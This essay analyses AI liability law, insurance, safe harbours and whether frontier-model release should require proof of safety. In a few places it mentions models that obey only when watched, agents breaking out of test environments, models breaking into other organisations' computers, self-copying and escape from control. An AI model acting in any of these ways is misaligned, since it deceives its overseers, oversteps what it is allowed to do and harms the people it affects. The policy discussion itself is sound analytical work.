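Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others. The settlement meant that no jury would decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

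Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to release the model sooner. OpenAI replied that their son had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. The two sides disagree about whether the design was defective and whether it caused his death, even though they have records of his conversations with ChatGPT.

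These cases may establish that a chatbot is a product and that a developer must consider how vulnerable people use it. They are a less useful guide to catastrophic misuse, where the victims never spoke to the model and may not know which one the attacker used.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

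| Ground | When liability has the advantage | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company knows more than the regulator | Favours liability, though developers also miss dangers |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for the worst accident | Favours regulation for the largest disasters |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify the company and prove their case | Favours regulation when an attacker hides which model he used |
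| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Favours liability, but few developers would need regulating |

Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. Frontier AI has some features of both cases. Liability has the advantage of relying on developers, who know more than regulators about their systems, but they have less reason to use that knowledge if they will not have to pay for the harm.

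Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $6 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a developer with $2 billion in assets can lose only $2 billion. Its expected liability is only $2 million, so it saves money by skipping the precaution.

| Developer | Chance of facing a successful suit after harm | Expected payment | Takes the $6 million precaution? |
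|---|---:|---:|---|
| Has $2 billion in assets | 100% | $2 million | No |
| Can pay the full $10 billion | 100% | $10 million | Yes |
| Can pay the full $10 billion | 50% | $5 million | No |
| Has $2 billion in assets | 50% | $1 million | No |

Courts could double the damages to correct for the 50% chance that a developer escapes liability, but this would work only against a developer that could pay $20 billion and would have no effect on the smaller one.

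Today's largest developers might be able to pay for a $10 billion disaster. But if the possible harm is $1 trillion, even a company with $100 billion in assets would bear only a tenth of the expected loss. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it pays nothing more for causing further harm. Noema makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people.

Companies have reasons to be careful besides the damages they expect to pay. Founders may be unwilling to risk a company they spent years building, and nobody wants to be responsible for mass deaths. Shavell argues that liability adds too little to these motives when the company is small compared with the harm it could cause.

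The choice between negligence and strict liability also matters. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that companies with limited assets often take more care under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company owes nothing. Suppose the $6 million precaution reduces the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, instead of removing it. For a developer with $7 billion in assets, the precaution lowers expected payments under strict liability from $7 million to $1.4 million. The $5.6 million saving is less than the precaution's cost, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, the precaution saves the whole $7 million, so the developer takes it.

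But that result assumes that a court knows which precautions are worth taking, and for frontier models often nobody does. Strict liability leaves that choice to the developer. It also gives the developer a reason to ask whether the model is worth releasing at all, because even a careful developer must pay for the harm its model causes, which it would not have to do under negligence. Strict liability therefore looks better when the developer can pay and knows more than the court, while negligence works better when the right precaution is clear but the developer is short of money.

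### Punishing near misses

Weil would address the insolvency problem by making developers pay earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse.

Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion in damages. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident. If that accident happened, a court could award $10 billion in punitive damages. The possibility of that award would raise the developer's expected liability by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which would give the developer a reason to fix the weakness before either event.

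That award would be 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so Weil's proposal would need substantial changes in the law. Even with those changes, a developer with $2 billion could not pay $10 billion.

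A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests that safety researchers could help lay the groundwork for such calculations. Billions of dollars would depend on their estimates, which would be open to the same objections as a developer's safety case.

Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. If a patch in the example halved the chance of the $50 million accident but left the chance of the disaster unchanged, the developer's expected punitive damages would still fall by half. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this concern and proposes basing the damages heavily on elasticity, meaning how much the catastrophic risk falls when a developer reduces the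 risk of the smaller accident. That would help if elasticity could be measured, but nobody yet knows how to measure it reliably.

Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that some disasters might come without any smaller accident first, leaving nothing to punish beforehand. He also accepts that liability cannot easily make a leading developer pay for the harm it causes by pushing competitors to hurry. Liability works best for risks that produce frequent, recognisable warnings, such as agents breaking out of their test environments.

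### Who would insure a frontier model?

Another fix is to require developers to buy insurance. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

A developer with $2 billion in assets has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. In the original example, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $10 million, and $8 million of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law required full cover, the developer would have to take the whole risk into account when deciding whether to release the model.

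Whether the developer would also take more care depends on what the insurer can check. If the insurer can confirm that the developer has taken the $6 million precaution, it can remove the $10 million premium for that risk, leaving the developer $4 million better off. If the insurer can't confirm this, the premium is the same with or without the precaution, so the developer skips it.

Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can lead to less care than no insurance. Suppose the precaution costs only $1 million. An uninsured developer with $2 billion at stake would take it, because it would otherwise expect to lose $2 million. A fully insured developer whose insurer cannot observe its care would skip it. Insurers therefore need much of the same evidence as a regulator, including tests, incident records and the access to check them.

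Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, so they do not prove that frontier developers are uninsurable. But a law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on release. Insurers would be making that decision on the same limited evidence as a regulator, without having to consider the model's public benefits.

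The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by limiting liability. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They suggest that a cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily and ensure that victims receive some money quickly. But if an accident could cause $10 billion in damage, a $2 billion cap would give even a rich developer the same weak incentive to prevent it as a developer with only $2 billion, so the safety standards would have to make up for the lost incentive.

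### Europe makes claims easier to prove

The EU has tried to help victims overcome the problems of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, when the old directive ends. Member states had to write the new rules into national law by the same date.

A victim still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link. But once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

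If the victim proves a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes a causal link. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim needs to show only that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The burden of proof shifts to the developer only after the victim has shown this much, and the developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

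In the hospital example, the directive would not reduce the developer's liability just because criminals also caused the harm. But the developer would be liable only if M were defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The patient's family could sue, but the hospital could not, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It also doesn't cover property that people use only for their profession.

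Developers keep some important defences. For example, a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot escape liability by failing to run a test that others knew how to run. But the defence would cover dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect, and many of the worries about advanced AI are about such dangers. Member states may remove the defence for certain products if they can justify doing so.

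The directive would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. The victim was a company, and OpenAI could argue that it had neither put the experimental models on the market nor begun using them commercially in Europe.

*Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI UK, says that most claimants cannot get a remedy because the burden of proving causation is too great. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary injuries, given the new presumptions. The claim is more convincing for an attack in which several models, a stolen password and an out-of-date computer all played a part.

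In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people who sued for negligence. It included rules on disclosure and, in some cases, a presumption linking a company's fault to the AI's output. It left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Later that year, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) argued that a special strict liability rule was still needed. For now, claims outside the Product Liability Directive depend mostly on national law.

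The closest American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would settle the recurring dispute in American courts over whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such. Victims could sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and developers could not use contracts to waive these rights. But a developer with too little money would still be unable to pay damages.

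### Why economists combine liability with tests

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares liability, testing and approval in one economic model. A developer first decides how novel to make its product. A more novel product is more useful, but its effects on other people are less predictable. The developer can then release it to everyone at once, or try it on a few users and use the results to decide whether to release it to everyone.

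Let *u* be the product's benefit, *h* the harm to each person, in the same units, and *N* the number of people besides the developer. Society gains from release only if (*N* + 1)*h* ≤ *u*. Without liability, the developer counts only the harm to itself and releases the product whenever *h* ≤ *u*. With 99 other people, it would accept up to 100 times as much harm per person as society should.

Requiring approval does not fully solve this problem. A regulator can block a product that turns out to be too harmful, but only after the developer has decided what to build. The developer will make the product too novel, because other people bear most of the harm from anything the regulator approves.

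Unlimited liability would solve the problem in this model, since the developer would pay for everyone's losses. With limited liability, the developer can still have a reason to release a product whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. Suppose immediate release would bring in $1 billion in revenue and benefit users by the same amount, but with a 10% chance of causing $15 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1.5 billion, which is more than the benefit. But if the developer can lose only its revenue, it still expects to keep $900 million, so it releases the product.

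If a test shows that the product would cause $15 billion in harm, the developer knows that it would lose all the revenue and so has nothing to gain from release.

| Who decides whether to test? | No liability | Liability up to the developer's revenue | Unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Too much risk | Good decisions only once the harm is known | Best result |
| The regulator requires a test | Still too much risk | Best result, if testing is worthwhile | Best result, if testing is worthwhile |

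Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best result, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm. Developers would not need a regulator's approval after the test, because liability would give them the right incentive when deciding whether to release the AI.

This conclusion depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, a trial with a tiny number of users reveals the harm perfectly and costs almost nothing. A real test may miss a danger, and a single user in the trial could cause a catastrophe. Delay may also do more harm than Guerreiro and colleagues expect. They assume that testing is short compared with the time people use the product. But OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and a 30-day test would take up 40% of that time.

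Even so, the result shows a weakness in relying on either rule alone. Tests can reveal dangers before a developer takes risks whose losses would fall on others, while liability gives the developer a reason to act on the results. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already found a general advantage in using both, because regulators don't know enough about each company to set the right precautions and companies don't always have to pay for the harm they cause.

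### Safety reports in court

Rules that require safety records can also make lawsuits easier to win. According to PauseAI UK's briefing, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act give victims no new right to sue. But the risk assessments and incident reports that these laws require could serve as evidence in a negligence case.

In the hospital example, an incident report could prove that the developer knew its filter had failed before. If the developer's safety framework described a stronger safeguard that it decided not to use, that could help the family show that a safer design was available. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can also matter, since an American court may use them to judge what a reasonable developer would have done.

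Compulsory records also make it harder for companies to avoid putting dangers in writing. They can help careful developers too. A developer that found a problem, fixed it and documented the tests can answer a negligence claim much better than a competitor with no records.

A safe harbour can undo much of this by protecting a developer from liability once it meets certain conditions. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

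Under such a rule, a report that would otherwise help victims prove carelessness could help the developer avoid paying them. Victims could still use the report to argue that the developer was reckless, but recklessness is much harder to prove. Oddly, the threshold would also let a family sue for ordinary carelessness after an accident that killed 90 people but not after one that killed 110.

Other proposals have offered narrower protection. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish certain technical information. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims.

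The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a serious case for giving companies some protection from liability. They argue that fear of lawsuits can discourage innovation that benefits society more than it benefits the company. If regulators can learn in advance how risky companies are and set standards accordingly, meeting a standard should sometimes remove liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

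Whether offering immunity from liability encourages precaution depends on what a developer must do to get it. Without immunity, the developer that can pay the full $10 billion would take the $6 million precaution. If it can get immunity by publishing a report that costs $100,000, it will publish the report and skip the precaution. If an independent body must first confirm that it took the precaution, it will spend the $6 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million. A developer with $2 billion in assets still would not, because it expects to pay only $2 million without immunity.

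Legislators could instead reduce only punitive damages for developers that pass an independent check. Victims could still use the safety records to claim compensation, and developers would have a reason to let someone examine their models before release.

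## Should release depend on proof of safety?

Lawsuits come only after the harm, so many people want a developer to prove that its model is safe before releasing it. Such a rule could be a sensible precaution or amount to a ban, depending mostly on what counts as proof.

### The case for making developers prove it

*Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes that a regulator name the risks and set a limit on the probability of each. The developer would have to show that it keeps every risk below its limit, and a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

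A developer could try to show that its model is safe using evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it, and how it was trained. One proposed test starts with 100 models that give identical answers. Some of them follow instructions only when their inputs suggest that someone is watching, and the developer must identify these by examining the models' internal workings. A developer that failed would have little reason to trust the same methods on its own model. The regulator would also consider how well the developer protects the model from theft, how its staff treat safety concerns, and how fast it could respond to an emergency.

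Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would add much to the case that a model is safe. Their risk limits also don't specify a time period, and a risk of one in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than one in 100,000 over all the years people use a model.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, bases his argument on the size of the danger. In December 2026 he told the Associated Press that the companies themselves see a good chance that building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, would end human life. He called this "comparable to playing Russian roulette".

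Russell thinks slowing AI development is not enough. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants "a barrier across the track" that developers may cross only once they have demonstrated the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. He accepts the delay if certification takes more than a year. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports that he would also require the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system to be about one in 100 million a year.

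Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports Russell saying that European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, that some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and that some of their engineers put it at 60–70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", but dividing those estimates by the nuclear limit gives a factor of only 1 million to 7 million. The limit is also yearly, while the estimates cover no stated period. If 10% is the risk over ten years, it is about 1% a year, or roughly 100,000 times the limit.

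The estimates are also personal guesses, and some cover outcomes other than extinction. Amodei's one in four, for example, was the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But Russell's argument holds even if the estimates are far off. If the 10% figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 100 times the nuclear limit. His argument is weaker against people who think nobody can put a useful number on the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. It also gives less reason to restrict today's models than future ones. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel, told Mint she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

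Another argument for requiring proof is that the developer profits from a release and knows most about its dangers, while other people bear most of the harm. This argument does not depend on any estimate of the risk of extinction. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. Her objection supports making developers produce the evidence, but it also means that somebody else should judge that evidence. Boeing, for example, had to prove that the 737 MAX was safe, but its own employees judged much of the evidence.

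### Is this a ban?

Present tests cannot prove that a frontier model is safe, so a rule that required literal proof would stop every release. Some supporters of such a rule would welcome that. Sanders and Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar renewed his call for a ban in response to Amodei's November essay. The group Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

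That is a coherent position, but its supporters should defend it as a ban. A standard of proof that nobody can meet would have the same effect without legislators having to vote openly for a ban.

Russell's position is harder to classify. In *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, an interview with Amitabh Sinha, he says a moratorium could be very short, because a company that developed safe artificial general intelligence tomorrow could go ahead with it. But he adds that it would have to be "really, really safe". In Handelsblatt's *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), he says companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, though he concedes that safety is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

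He therefore suggests starting with "red lines" against obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as AI systems copying themselves uncontrollably, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These are much clearer than a general demand for safety, but Russell told Sinha that they would still be very difficult to enforce, because nobody understands how the systems work. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. A developer that had to rule this out completely probably couldn't release any model capable of hacking.

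Other supporters ask for less than certainty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would instead block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds, so we cannot tell whether his rule would stop any model now on sale. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even the safety standard that Anthropic offers the industry as an example "woefully inadequate".

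The objection that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban is decisive if proof means certainty, because developers could not provide it. The objection applies to a lower standard only if developers could not meet that standard either.

### What a delay costs

Refusing or delaying a release can also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His forecast is a hope rather than an estimate, and his company sells the technology. But if the forecast is even partly right, a long delay would do great harm, as slow drug approvals once did.

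A short delay in releasing a new model does less harm than a halt to research would, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose better medical treatments would save 100,000 lives for each year they arrive sooner. A 60-day review that stopped all research would lead to about 16,400 deaths. But if the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one does, the review delays progress by only six days, which would lead to about 1,640 deaths. Suppose also that the disaster the regulator fears would kill 10 million people. The review is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than about one in 6,000.

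Delays in drug regulation may matter more for medicine than delays in releasing AI models. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants drug regulators to prepare for AI methods that could replace some of the slower experiments. A government could therefore be strict about releasing new models and still bring their medical benefits forward.

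### Who can afford the evidence?

Evidence of safety costs about the same for small and large developers. If a safety case costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 40% to the cost of a $50 million model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) argues that a threshold based on training computation would spare smaller developers, and that compliance would cost frontier companies only a small fraction of their development spending, though he doesn't estimate that fraction. He also expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, but OpenAI released two versions of Astra within 75 days. A company that spends billions could still afford five safety cases a year at $20 million each. The burden would be greatest for a company about to cross the threshold for the first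 time.

Many critics worry more about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks argues that companies that want to slow down can do so without the government, and that they are really asking for protection from competition. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports both objections.

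Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without being ordered to, which shows that Sacks is partly right. But a company that waits alone may lose its lead. Companies that agree to wait together may break competition law, so Amodei wants an exemption. A government requirement to prove safety would not need one, and would be less likely to produce a cartel than an agreement among companies on how fast to go, because each company would deal with the regulator separately.

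A regulator could still favour the companies it knows best. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Amodei's June essay did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and for the power to block models to be limited to four named risks. The unexplained order against Anthropic that same month showed that these limits are essential. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) calls suspicion of the companies' motives natural, but points out that banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy are rightly regulated too.

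CCIA's $600 billion estimate for preempting state AI laws does not measure the cost of proving safety. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises taxable income. It also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with releasing a frontier model.

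### Rivals and copies

A country that makes its developers wait for a safety review may fall behind one that does not. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. How quickly a safety rule would use up that lead depends on what developers are allowed to do during the review.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model every 75 days and each one needs a 60-day review. If the developer can build the next model during the review, every release comes 60 days late, and its lead over Chinese developers shrinks just once, by 60 days. If it has to stop work during each review, 75 days of progress takes 135 days, and its lead shrinks by more than five months every year. A six-month lead would be gone in about 14 months if the Chinese developers kept up their pace, though they might slow down if they depend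 partly on copying American models.

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, though it gives no source. If this is about right, the United States can delay somewhat without losing its lead. The article also notes that in November 2024 the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. This shows that rivals can make a narrow safety agreement, but neither side had to give up much. An agreement on releasing models would require both to give up a lot more, and each would want to inspect the other.

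Open-weight models create a similar problem even without a hostile government. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed models by about four months. If a closed model spent a year in certification, an open model with similar abilities might be available for the last eight months of that year. A law could require developers to prove that an open model is safe even after users remove its safeguards, but it would not bind developers abroad.

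Four months is still useful if defenders use the closed model to find and fix flaws in that time. It is much less useful against a biological weapon, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. According to ERR's *TI pioneer*, Russell thinks it is impossible to stop software from spreading, so he wants manufacturers to build unremovable locks into AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, which would make such a rule easier to enforce. But the rule would not affect chips already in use, and somebody would still have to decide which models the locks should block.

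### Where should the gate be, and who would staff it?

A rule that applies only at release does not cover models that a company trains and uses internally. Belfield suggests that developers should first assess the risks of each large training run and might eventually need approval before starting it, as with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Under Amodei's November proposal, companies would assess a new frontier model when they began training it and when they began using it internally, and regulators could block either step. At the start of training, the evidence would mostly be forecasts and security plans, because the model would not exist yet.

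Earlier checks close this gap but make it harder to stay ahead of rivals. Amodei would also bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. A longer wait gives people more time to study the model, but it directly slows development, which a release review doesn't necessarily do.

All of this requires expert staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for federal regulation and finds that most of what the proposal needs to work does not exist yet, including ways to measure risk, definitions of thresholds, and institutions to carry out the assessments.

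Reviewing models may require only a modest number of people. Suppose five developers each release five models a year, and 20 specialists spend a month on each model. That is 500 months of work, or about 45 full-time staff. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $23 million a year, more than twice the budget of the federal testing centre but very little for the industry to pay in fees. Finding them would be harder, because the companies under review want to hire the same people. They would also need secure facilities. The Hindustan Times article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched a cyberattack while testing a frontier model.

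Even a regulator with good staff may lack the knowledge to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Amodei credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with this general objection to regulation. The developer can give the regulator information about the model, but neither of them knows how millions of people will use it.

### Regulating use instead

Some critics would not restrict development and would deal with harm where it occurs. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposes this in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce risks, and makers of widely used models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing common law. The proposal would also bar certain new state AI laws for three years.

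Ball's best argument is that ordinary liability already applies to AI, whereas a federal statute has long shielded internet services from much of it. Rules on particular uses could add to the protection that liability provides. For example, a hospital might have to show that its diagnostic software works on its own patients, which is much easier than showing that a general model is safe everywhere.

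Rules on how AI is used suit harms from lawful use, where someone knows what the model is for and can be held responsible for the result. They would do little about criminals, who ignore such rules, or about a model that escapes during training. Ball asked politicians for a few years of restraint before the 2026 break-ins. Those break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, so a rule on how customers use them would not have applied.

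### One model, four standards

Much of the dispute is about how safe a model must be and how certain anyone must be that it is that safe. Suppose a developer wants to release K, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at biology. A criminal might use K to start an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage. Assessors' best estimate of the chance is one in 200,000 a year, but the evidence is consistent with anything from one in 2 million to one in 20,000. Their best estimate for a similar model already on sale is one in 150,000 a year. The developer could halve K's risk by spending another $1 million a year on monitoring, but has not.

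| Standard | What the developer must show | Result for K |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | No chance of the epidemic | Never released |
| Numerical threshold | A chance below one in 100,000 a year | Released on the best estimate, blocked on the highest plausible one |
| No worse than existing models | A chance no higher than one in 150,000 a year | Released on the best estimates |
| Reasonable care | Every precaution that is worth its cost | Released once the developer pays for the monitoring |

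The absolute standard would block the release of every useful model. Developers would also have no reason to make a model safer unless they could remove the risk entirely.

A numerical threshold rewards improvement, but the law must specify how certain the developer has to be. If the best estimate is enough, K passes even though its real risk could be five times the limit. If the whole plausible range must be below the limit, K fails, and the developer has a reason to gather better evidence. A limit on each model's risk also does not cap the total risk. Twenty models as risky as K, used in different ways by different criminals, would together carry a risk of about one in 10,000 a year.

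Comparing K with existing models avoids blocking it for giving help that criminals can already get elsewhere. But if the existing models are too dangerous, an equally dangerous K would still pass. And if tests cannot detect a 10% rise in risk, each new model could pass while being 10% riskier than the last. After 25 releases, or five years at five releases a year, the risk would be almost 11 times as high.

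Reasonable care requires the monitoring because it costs $1 million and halves the expected damage of $5 million a year, saving $2.5 million. It would not require a precaution that cost $5 million and had the same effect. But if the risk is really one in 20,000, the expected damage is $50 million a year, and even the $5 million precaution is well worth the money. Someone still has to estimate the risk. Once the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution, it may release K however much risk remains.

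### How much harm, and can anyone undo it?

The right standard also depends on what could go wrong. If the worst K could do was delete files that customers could restore from backups, demanding proof of safety before release would cause delay for little benefit. It would be enough to require reasonable care and hold the developer liable for harm, because the victims would know whom to sue and the developer could afford to pay.

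Reversibility matters even when the yearly risk is the same. If K's developer runs the model on its own servers and retires it after six months, the total chance of an epidemic is about one in 400,000. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for 20 years, the total is about one in 10,000, even if nobody removes the safeguards. With a limit of one in 100,000 over a model's lifetime, only the hosted version would pass.

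No standard works well for a model that could escape human control and build its own successors. There is no comparable model to measure it against, tests cannot show that the risk is below one in 100 million a year, and a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still cause a disaster. The regulator would have to either ban the model or accept a risk that nobody can measure. Russell's case for a barrier is strongest for such a model, and it does not depend on the belief that ordinary chatbots threaten humanity.

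Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in June that frontier models should face rules like those for aircraft, but that stricter measures may be necessary if they come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". He and Russell therefore disagree less about whether models could become that dangerous than about when to start treating them as that dangerous, and whether anyone should be allowed to build them.

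A law with different standards for different dangers would need to sort models into classes, and developers would have a reason to argue for a more lenient class. Legislators could put the burden of proof on developers here too, by treating every model as part of the strictest class until its developer shows otherwise.
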